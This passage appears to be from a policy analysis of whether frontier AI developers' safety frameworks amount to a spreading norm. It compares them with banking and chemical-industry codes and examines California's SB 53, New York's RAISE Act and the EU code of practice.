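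| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's grade, July 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D+ |

The graders agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that even they need to improve a great deal. They disagree about Google DeepMind. The institute raised the company's grade, while Stelling and colleagues scored version 3.0 of its framework lower than version 2.0 on several criteria. SaferAI scores only the framework's wording, whereas many other assessments also consider evidence such as safety research and reports on particular models.

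These grades don't measure whether a company follows its framework, so a company could score well by writing ambitious promises and ignoring them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

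xAI offers a rare chance to compare a document with a release. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and limits. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a broken commitment. They add that the model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft, and that xAI then left those thresholds out of the finished version. The charge is a little too strong. In the draft, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" test results, gave the thresholds as examples, and excluded models already in development. It probably broke no firm promise, but only because it had made so few. A document that allows a company to carry on exactly as before is a good example of ceremonial adoption.

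Amazon's behaviour suggests otherwise. Amazon says in its report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that it tests its Nova models against the thresholds in its framework. If so, the framework has affected at least some engineers' work. This is Amazon's own account, though, and running tests is much cheaper than holding back a product. Microsoft still credits Seoul in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and has added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers. A company that cared only about the 2025 deadline had no need to do this, but the European code covers both risks and may be the real reason Microsoft added them.

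### Judging each rule

The best case for calling Seoul a cascade is that twelve companies on three continents published frameworks although nobody could punish them for refusing, and did so for a summit whose agenda had largely shifted away from safety. Even the laggards behaved as if they owed the public something. Ceremonial adoption doesn't defeat this argument, because conformity and the wish for approval partly drive cascades in Finnemore and Sikkink's theory. A company that publishes a framework only for appearance has still accepted that a responsible developer is supposed to have one.

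The strongest argument against a cascade is that two governments recruited most of the adopters at once and gave them a deadline. Adoption nearly stopped after the deadline passed, and it did not spread to developers outside the pledge. In a cascade, each adoption makes the next more likely, but here a single event can explain nearly all of them. I give this argument more weight than the case for a cascade because it explains the months after Paris as well as those before.

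The publication rule spread quickly among the signatories, but mostly because companies were keeping a promise to publish by a deadline. Stronger evidence of a cascade would be a large developer now publishing its own framework even though it had never signed the pledge and no law required it to publish.

The testing rule spread almost as far, with nine of the twelve frameworks including tests against stated thresholds. It is also the rule companies are most likely to follow in practice, and Amazon says it does. But companies need to know what their models can do anyway, so their testing is weak evidence of a cascade.

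Companies adopted the wording of the safeguards rule more than its substance. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies described their protections against misuse in general terms, without saying which ones applied at which threshold. No company scored above 25 percent for showing that these protections would be sufficient.

The stopping rule did not cascade, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leading developers had since weakened it. By contrast, xAI promised in June 2026 to continue developing a model only if it judged the risks acceptable. The promise uses the language of the European code, so European law is a more likely cause than its rivals' example.

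The scrutiny rule did not cascade either. Outsiders can grade the published documents, but they mostly depend on the companies for access to models and test results. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

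## Comparing the case with the Equator Principles and other industry codes

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, so it is too early to tell whether the norm will last. Older industry codes have longer records, and they are a closer comparison than women's suffrage or the land-mine ban because their members, like AI developers, compete for customers. A company that keeps a costly promise may lose business to one that never made it, and companies can usually leave a voluntary code just by saying so. Rivals that agree on what they will refuse to do may also be accused of breaking competition law, which is not a problem for states that sign a treaty.

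Researchers have applied the norm life cycle to companies before. In *Making Corporate Social Responsibility a Global Concern* (2010), Lisbeth Segerlund used it to trace the idea that multinational companies should protect human and labour rights wherever they operate. She followed the idea through five campaigning organizations, including the Clean Clothes Campaign. In her account, the norm emerged in the 1970s and cascaded in the 1990s, when initiatives multiplied and campaigners targeted Nike. She describes internalization, the next stage, as only "incipient".

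By that standard AI developers moved very fast, since the rush of February 2025 came only 17 months after Anthropic's first policy. But corporate responsibility is a broad idea, which makes it harder to test than a single code with a list of members. *Self-Regulation in Collaborative Environments* (Bos, Contreras and Kleimeier, 2016) cites research that found about two thousand forms of corporate self-regulation by the early 2000s, but the number of initiatives is weak evidence of what happens in factories.

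### The origins of the Equator Principles

The Equator Principles are a voluntary code for project finance, in which banks lend to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines and are repaid from what the projects earn. Before 2003 the banking industry had no common rules on the environmental and social risks of this lending, and campaigners publicly attacked banks for financing destructive projects. *Banking on Sustainability*, a study of the code's origins, says these campaigns played an important role. It adds that attitudes inside the banks were changing and that the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, helped make an agreement possible.

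The IFC already had environmental and social policies for its own lending. It advised the banks for several months as they drafted a code based on those policies, so they did not have to invent or defend a new standard. In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Christopher Wright argued that international organizations were increasingly legitimizing voluntary business rules of this kind. He also argued that campaigners' power over companies depends on how legitimate the campaigners' norms are and on the openings that a market's structure gives them.

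Ten banks from seven countries adopted the Principles on 4 June 2003: ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup, Crédit Lyonnais, Credit Suisse, HVB, Rabobank, Royal Bank of Scotland, WestLB and Westpac. They had underwritten about 30 percent of the world's syndicated project loans the year before, according to IFC (2003). *Drawing the line*, published in the trade publication IJGlobal, put their share at more than a third, based on IJGlobal's own league tables. By market share, the code therefore started at about the level where Finnemore and Sikkink would look for a tipping point.

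### What a member bank must do

Suppose a company asks a member bank to help finance a $400 million dam. The bank puts the project in category A, B or C, for high, medium or low risk. A dam that would displace villages falls in category A, so the company must have the dam's likely effects assessed, consult the people affected, give them a way to complain, and write a plan for managing the harm. Outside high-income countries, the project must also meet the IFC's standards. An independent consultant reviews the work, and the loan contract commits the company to the plan. If the company will not or cannot comply, the bank must not lend.

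At first the code covered only projects costing at least $50 million. The 2006 revision lowered this threshold to $10 million. It also required banks to report publicly, according to elEconomista's *Equator Principles Celebrate Five Years of Positive Environmental Impact*. Revisions in 2013 and 2020 extended the code to some corporate loans and added assessments of climate and human rights risks.

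Member banks now report every year on the projects they have financed and on how they apply the code. Full members must also have their procedures independently reviewed at least every three years, according to the Equator Principles website. But the small office that runs the code does not verify these reports, as it states in *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. Banks also need a client's consent to name a project, and the watchdog group BankTrack finds that many project names are missing.

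### Growth in membership

Bos and colleagues list the institutions that adopted the code in each year up to 2010:

| Year | New adopters | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004 | 6 | 20 |
| 2005 | 6 | 26 |
| 2006 | 6 | 32 |
| 2007 | 12 | 44 |
| 2008 | 7 | 51 |
| 2009 | 9 | 60 |
| 2010 | 3 | 63 |

These totals are too low because they come from a later membership list that omits some early members, such as WestLB. By comparison, IFC reported 40 members when the banks revised the code in 2006. Membership had grown to 100 institutions from 37 countries by November 2019, according to Equator Banks Act (2019), a campaign for stricter rules, and later reached 138.

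The adoption of the Equator Principles looks much more like a cascade than what followed the Seoul pledge. Banks kept joining for about twenty years without a common deadline, and the code spread from Europe, North America and Australia to countries such as Brazil, China, Nigeria and Egypt. In 2003, none of the ten largest project lenders in the database that Bos and colleagues used was a member. By 2010, seven were, and they accounted for 78 percent of the ten lenders' project lending. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers did not count WestLB as a member.

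### Why banks joined

Wright and Rwabizambuga (2006), in *Institutional pressures, corporate reputation and voluntary codes of conduct*, examined the Equator Principles in terms of reputation and outside pressures on banks. Bos and colleagues later tried to measure the pressure that comes from other banks.

Large projects usually need more money than one bank wants to risk, so several banks lend together in a syndicate. If one of them has adopted the Principles and another has not, the adopter must do the extra checks and its partner benefits without sharing the work. The adopter therefore has a reason to want its partner to join, whether or not either bank cares about the environment.

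Bos and colleagues tested the idea on 41,403 pairs of banks that arranged loans together between 2003 and 2010. For each pair, they calculated the share of one bank's syndicated loans that involved the other. If a member bank had arranged 100 syndicated loans, five of them with a particular non-member, the pressure on the non-member would be 5 percent. They then estimated whether banks under more pressure adopted the code sooner, allowing for their project lending, their home country and whether BankTrack had criticized them.

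They did adopt sooner. The estimated hazard ratio was 2.575, so a bank involved in all of a member's loans would adopt at about two and a half times the rate of a bank involved in none. That comparison is extreme because the average pressure was 1 percent, though Bos and colleagues report that 4 percent of banks faced pressure of 50 percent or more. For a more realistic increase of three percentage points, they report an 8 percent higher rate of adoption. That calculation appears to treat the hazard ratio as if it were its own logarithm, and the reported ratio implies an increase of only about 3 percent. Having many partners in the code seems to have mattered more, because each additional partner was associated with an almost 7 percent higher rate of adoption.

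Campaigns also seem to have worked. Banks that BankTrack had linked to a harmful project were 34 percent more likely to adopt the code afterwards, although this effect disappeared when the analysis used only the strongest peer pressure on each bank.

None of this shows one bank urging another to join. Banks that lend together may have similar clients and face the same critics. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing partners that had adopted the code with partners that had not, but a bank might still have joined for reasons it shared with its partners.

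Joining also cost most banks little. Project finance made up only about 1 percent of members' lending, and Bos and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no effect on share prices when banks joined. The Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* lists a membership fee of £7,500 for 2026.

### Whether lending changed

The evidence on lending is weaker than the evidence on joining. *Banking on Sustainability* found that ABN AMRO, Barclays and Citigroup had built the Principles into their credit policies and staff training, though their reports varied in completeness. Incomplete reporting was still a concern in 2010, when Macve and Chen studied its shortcomings in *The "equator principles"*.

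BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes the group's 2020 review of 37 projects that members had financed in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. The code requires both a process for consulting local people and a way for them to complain. BankTrack found no evidence of at least one of these in 24 projects, including 16 where it found neither. BankTrack campaigns against many of these projects, and it chose sectors where problems were likely, so the figures may not be typical of all Equator lending. It also had no comparison group. Projects without an Equator lender might have done even worse, in which case the code would have helped despite the many failures.

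Extending the code has been easier than enforcing it. After member banks financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, campaigners demanded in 2017 that the code rule out new fossil fuel projects and protect Indigenous peoples' rights. The banks revised the code, but BankTrack says the revision did not meet those demands. The banks' association also promised in 2019 to consider a complaints process for the whole initiative, but its chair later said there would not be one.

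Wright (2011), in *Global Banks the Environment and Human Rights*, gives an example from Citigroup, one of the founders of the Principles. Charles Prince, who announced the bank's adoption of them in 2003, was its chief executive in 2007 when he defended its part in a boom of risky buyout loans by saying, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Those loans were not project finance and broke no Equator rule. Still, the same executive could support restraint in a small part of the business while competition pushed the bank to take more risk elsewhere.

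### The American banks leave

In March 2024 the Equator Principles website no longer listed JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America or Wells Fargo as members. Citi had been a founder, and the other three had joined by 2006. All four told Reuters that the Principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*).

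The exits followed changes to the code's governance and its rules for members, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*. A new company had replaced the banks' association that January. The exits also came during a wider retreat by American financial firms from environmental initiatives. Either the changes or the retreat could explain the exits, but Donald Trump's election victory cannot, because it came eight months later.

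Campaigners treated leaving the Equator Principles as a breach. Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) pointed out that Citi had boasted about being a founding signatory. The banks' reassurances suggest they still thought they owed the public some standard on project risk, which is the kind of evidence Finnemore and Sikkink look for. But a bank that is only "informed" by a code can decide case by case how much of it to follow, and no longer has to report on the results.

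Membership had fallen to 126 by June 2026. At least four institutions, including Commerzbank, joined during 2025, so at least sixteen must have left since the peak, though some of these may have closed or merged. The Nordic bank Nordea left in April 2026, so the departures were not only American. New members are still joining, such as Sweden's export credit agency in September (Equator Principles, 2026). The code has lost some of its most important members but has not collapsed.

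### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, was open to nearly any chemical company, and nobody checked whether members followed it. The industry's trade association created the code in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company suffered when a careless one had an accident. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade-association codes, found that they tend to arise in industries the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

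Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste, but it chose its own targets. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company on those grounds by the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

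King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Large plants usually pollute more, so King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with its own record before and after joining, but few companies joined or left during those years, so this test had few cases to draw on. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that the code made its members improve faster.

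Toxic emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half over the period. Members' emissions fell too, so an observer who looked only at members would have thought the code was successful. King and Lenox could see the problem only because they had records for non-members. Membership may even have helped dirty companies by making them look like everyone else. King and Lenox also mention that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were.

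The code became stricter in 2005, when it began to require independent certification, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* describes. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that outside auditors now check nearly 1,200 plants. A code that starts weak can become stricter, but this industry took about fifteen years to accept outside checks.

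### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance grew much faster than the Equator Principles and lasted less than five years. Banks founded it in April 2021 under a United Nations programme and promised to bring the carbon emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

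In 2022, several large American banks reportedly threatened to leave the alliance over plans to enforce the targets more strictly. The alliance then said it would impose no additional requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. This kept the banks in for another two years.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in early December 2024, a month after Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and on 7 January 2025 JPMorgan Chase became the last of the six largest American banks to leave, American Banker reported in *JPMorgan becomes the last big U.S. bank to quit climate-banking group*. Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke competition law, according to *Net-Zero Banking Alliance folds after mass exodus by members*. Canadian and British banks left too.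 In April 2025 the alliance gave members more flexibility in setting climate targets, but on 3 October it announced that the remaining members had voted to close it. Its guidance is still available to any bank.

The exits look like a cascade in reverse. In Granovetter's model, a bank might stay only while enough of its peers do, so one departure can set off the next. But the election affected all six American banks at once, which may be why they left together, much as the Paris deadline led AI companies to publish together. The later departures in Canada and Britain are better evidence that banks were reacting to each other.

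A likely reason the Equator Principles survived the loss of their American members, and the net-zero alliance did not, is that the alliance required much more of banks. The Equator Principles cover how a bank checks a small part of its lending, and nearly any project can pass if the client cooperates. A net-zero target could require a bank to turn away profitable oil and gas customers across its whole business. The Equator rules also state that each bank decides for itself and that members must not organize a boycott, which gives critics less reason to allege collusion.

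### How AI developers compare

The table sets the two surviving codes beside the frontier safety frameworks that followed the Seoul pledge.

| Feature | Equator Principles | Responsible Care | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Ten principles, based on IFC standards | Guiding principles and six detailed codes | A short pledge, then a separate framework for each company |
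| Why members want rivals to join | Partners share the work of checking loans | Companies share a reputation | Rivals would face similar costs |
| Regular reports | Yearly and public | Yearly, to the association | No common report under the pledge |
| Outside checks | Review every three years, but the central office verifies nothing | None at first, certification since 2005 | Vary by company |
| Removal of members | De-listing | Allowed, but never used by 2000 | No procedure in the pledge |

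AI developers have the same reputation problem as chemical companies. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring suspicion and regulation on all of them, so careful developers have a reason to want careless ones to improve. Chemical companies wrote a code for the same reason, but the code did not work. A code can improve an industry's image without making its products safer, and careless companies benefit from the better image too.

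Developers mostly lack the banks' daily reason to recruit each other. A bank saves work when its partner joins the code. When a rival publishes a safety framework, a developer still has to do just as much testing of its own, and it gains only if the rival actually accepts the same restraint. Some AI companies do work together (Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed models through a joint board), but most leading developers build and sell their models separately. A closer equivalent to a syndicate would be a cloud company that refused to sell models from developers without a framework. Bos and colleagues conclude that self-regulation suits industries whose firms collaborate closely, and that mandatory rules may suit others better. By that reasoning, AI development is poorly suited to self-regulation.

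Developers also lack a common standard to report against. Two banks that call a dam "category A" mean roughly the same thing, but two developers can use different thresholds for the same danger. There is no public record of AI harms like the one for toxic emissions, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison to find out whether companies with frameworks release safer models than those without.

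King and Lenox thought codes need "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. Their example of success was the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety institute inspected plants and could turn to a federal regulator when a company would not cooperate. Like frontier AI, that industry had few companies, but they hardly competed with one another, while AI developers compete intensely.

AI developers are probably more exposed to politics than project lenders were. The Equator Principles could lose four of the largest American banks and still have well over 100 members elsewhere. Nine of the twelve companies with published frameworks are American, including all four that took part in METR's pilot study. A hostile government in Washington could therefore pressure most of the norm's critical actors at once. A joint promise to pause might also attract competition complaints like those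 the banks faced, although separate frameworks make that less likely.

AI developers can drop their commitments more easily than the banks could, because they write their own frameworks. JPMorgan had to leave the Equator Principles to escape their requirements, and Reuters reported the departure as soon as the website changed. A developer can remove a promise from its own framework and stay on every list of adopters. The number of published frameworks could therefore stay at twelve, or rise, while the norm weakens.

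Like the Equator Principles, the publication rule costs little to follow and leaves most of a company's business unchanged, so it could last for decades, even if a few important companies withdraw. The stopping rule is closer to a net-zero target because it may require a company to give up its most valuable product while its rivals continue. The banks' experience suggests that companies will keep such a promise only while it requires little of them or their main competitors are also bound by it.

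## Separating acceptance of the norm from legal obligation

Unlike the Equator Principles, a law can bind a company's competitors. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Publication is therefore weaker evidence that a company accepts the norm than it was in February 2025, when companies that published were at least keeping a voluntary promise.

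Finnemore and Sikkink expect written rules to help a norm spread. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes the publication rule clearer by requiring a framework to cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk. A post like IBM's would not qualify. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to make a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised or escapes control.

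The norm also helped produce the law. California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators copied the sentence almost word for word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

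### What each text took over and left out

SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe what they do. A developer chooses its own thresholds and explains how it applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of these. The developer must also explain how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 does not forbid the release or internal use if that review goes badly.

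California requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the state can enforce a stopping rule against a company that has included one. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the rule out. A company can also delete the rule later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further, barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that prohibition. California's text replaced much of the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

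The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, is slightly stricter than SB 53. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds the framework requirements otherwise identical.

Only the European text contains the stopping rule. Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the risks before continuing, and withhold, restrict or recall the model where necessary. Companies still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but for the main risks those criteria must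 include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not reached, and a margin for testing errors.

The code is also the strictest of the three on outside scrutiny. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already shown to be safe. Signatories normally cannot delay an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable promise in any of the twelve frameworks, so the European drafters went beyond what the industry had accepted on this point.

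The code is weaker on publication. A signatory sends its full framework to the European AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Rule | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full framework, with redactions | Full framework, with redactions | Full text to regulators, public summary where necessary |
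| Testing | Against the developer's own thresholds | Against the developer's own thresholds | Against measurable levels, throughout a model's life |
| Safeguards | As the developer's framework describes | As the developer's framework describes | Enough to make the risk acceptable |
| Stopping | Only if the developer's framework includes it | Only if the developer's framework includes it | Covers development, release and use |
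| Scrutiny | Developer describes its use of outsiders | Same, plus a state office that can write rules | Access for independent evaluators |

The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the code is one way to show compliance. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties, but has not promised to follow Measure 4.2.

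### Which models SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and only large frontier developers need a framework.

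The law therefore identifies the company first and then the models to which its duties apply. Suppose Northlight, the invented company from earlier, had revenue of $600 million last year and has trained two models:

| Model | Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Birch | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.8 × 10^26 | No |

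Alder makes Northlight a large frontier developer, so Northlight must publish a framework. But the framework need only cover Northlight's frontier models, and Northlight must produce a transparency report and incident reports only for Alder, even if better training methods have made Birch the more capable model. If Northlight had trained only Birch, SB 53 would not apply to it.

The whistleblower protections are broader because they cover catastrophic risks from any general-purpose model a frontier developer builds. Northlight could not legally punish a safety employee for warning the attorney general about such a risk from Birch.

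Many real models may be in Birch's position. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a forum user, backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it can be compared directly with California's threshold. SB 53 therefore probably required no transparency report for most of the year's Claude models.

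Anthropic is almost certainly still a large frontier developer. It has published a framework to comply with SB 53, and its statement about "most" models allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the exceptions may include the larger Mythos and Fable models.

A more efficient rival might fall outside SB 53 entirely, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods need about a third as many for the same result. A company using those methods could then match Fable 5.0 without exceeding the threshold. These are rough guesses, and outsiders find training compute hard to estimate. Nesov had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks several of them fell below 10^26.

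California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models the law covers. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so a Claude model could easily be above Europe's threshold but below California's.

### What companies said about the rules

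The European Commission (2025) published a list of the code's signatories in August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, while xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

xAI's choice tells outsiders more than a full signature would. It accepted the chapter that contains the stopping rule while objecting to the code's copyright provisions, so safety was evidently not its main complaint. But xAI had to comply with the AI Act anyway, and signing made this easier to demonstrate. Nor does Meta's refusal show that it rejected the norm, since its own framework at the time contained firm promises to halt.

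Mistral had no public framework by June 2026, but it may have given one to the AI Office. If so, a count of published frameworks would miss it.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored California's SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The law adds few costs for a company that already complies and more for rivals that don't, so such a company gives up little by endorsing it. OpenAI was more guarded and, in an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

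Anthropic has since asked for rules that could restrict it much more. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results. That authority would include the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Both American laws leave the decision to stop with the developer. The proposal is better evidence of acceptance than the endorsement of SB 53, though Anthropic gives up nothing unless a government adopts the proposal.

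### Conduct that the law does not explain

The wording of new frameworks has become weak evidence that a company accepts the norm. METR (2025) offers a free template, based mainly on the European code, with sample language and blank sections. A company can fill it in without thinking much about the norm.

Conduct beyond the legal minimum is more useful evidence that a developer accepts a norm. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. No American law requires this, and if the evaluators arrive and can report freely, it would be good evidence that Anthropic accepts the scrutiny rule.

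Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, are a less obvious case. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents broadly match what SB 53 and the European code already require. But developers send California their assessments of internally used models in confidence, and they send their European reports to the AI Office. The Risk Reports go beyond the law mainly because Anthropic publishes them, with some redactions.

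Another test is how developers behave where no law applies. Anthropic releases a system card, a detailed account of a model's tests and risks, with each new model. If most of its 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California did not require those cards, though European law may have required some of the same testing. A card for a model below both the Californian and European thresholds would be quite good evidence that Anthropic accepts the testing norm, although a company may also find it easier to treat all its models alike.

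The American laws may also disappear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. If a court struck down SB 53 and nothing replaced it, outsiders could see which American developers kept publishing. Developers that sell in Europe would still have duties there, so the best evidence of acceptance would be what they continued to publish beyond those duties.

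### Anthropic's two documents

A company may also separate its legal duties from its voluntary promises. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where this differs from the law.

Comparing the compliance framework with the RSP shows roughly what the law added. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's February 2026 revision of the RSP left out radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations. SB 53 covers all three, so the law is probably the main reason they remain in the compliance framework.

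The RSP also contains material that SB 53 does not require, such as safety recommendations for the whole industry and a threshold for AI that could replace Anthropic's own researchers. This voluntary material is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks a responsible developer should do.

Breaking a voluntary promise has fewer legal consequences, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, and not as any statute defines the term. SB 53 uses its own definition of catastrophic risk to define a framework, so Anthropic could argue that the RSP is not a framework under the law. If a court agreed, the state could not fine Anthropic just for breaking a promise found only in the RSP. The law would still forbid Anthropic from making materially false statements about how it manages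 catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but the episode shows that the law gives little protection to promises outside the document a developer uses to comply with it.

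OpenAI also has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. Samadi (2026) examines both in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. xAI uses European legal terms in its main framework, so it is harder to tell which of its promises it would have made without a legal obligation.

A firm stopping rule in a company's compliance document would be stronger evidence that the company accepts the norm than either a voluntary promise or bare compliance. No American law requires such a rule, and by including one the company would give California's attorney general grounds to fine it if it continued with a dangerous model.

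## Checking whether developers have internalized the norm

A stopping rule in a compliance document is only a promise. Evidence of internalization has to come from conduct, because a developer that says nothing about a norm may either fully accept it or be indifferent to it. Outsiders can best tell the two apart when following the norm requires a sacrifice. A developer that tests a model, finds nothing worrying and launches on time behaves the same way whether or not it cares about the rules. Outsiders can learn much more from what it does if the tests go badly a week before the launch.

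The checklist below is for finding such moments and signs that a rule has become routine. Finnemore and Sikkink do not provide a checklist, but this one follows from their view that law, professional training and habit entrench a norm.

| Item | What outsiders could observe | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule applies when it delays a product | A launch or training run waits for tests or safeguards | A technical or commercial delay that the company presents as caution |
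| The company admits a breach | It names the rule it broke and explains why | A report on what a model did wrong that leaves out the company's own promises |
| The rule is part of procedures, budgets and jobs | Reserved computing power, fixed steps before launch, a named person who can refuse | A policy that staff never need to consult |
| Staff and their profession expect it | Employees object when managers skip a step, and outside experts back them | Statements from people hired to make them |
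| New companies adopt it unasked | A start-up publishes a framework without a pledge or a law | Publication just before a legal deadline |
| It survives new leaders and stronger rivals | The company keeps the rule after its champions leave or a competitor pulls ahead | The company keeps the document but drops the costly part |

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter level of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required ASL-3. The company started preparing anyway because it expected that a model released soon afterwards might require it. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 standard, so it applied the stricter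 level selectively.

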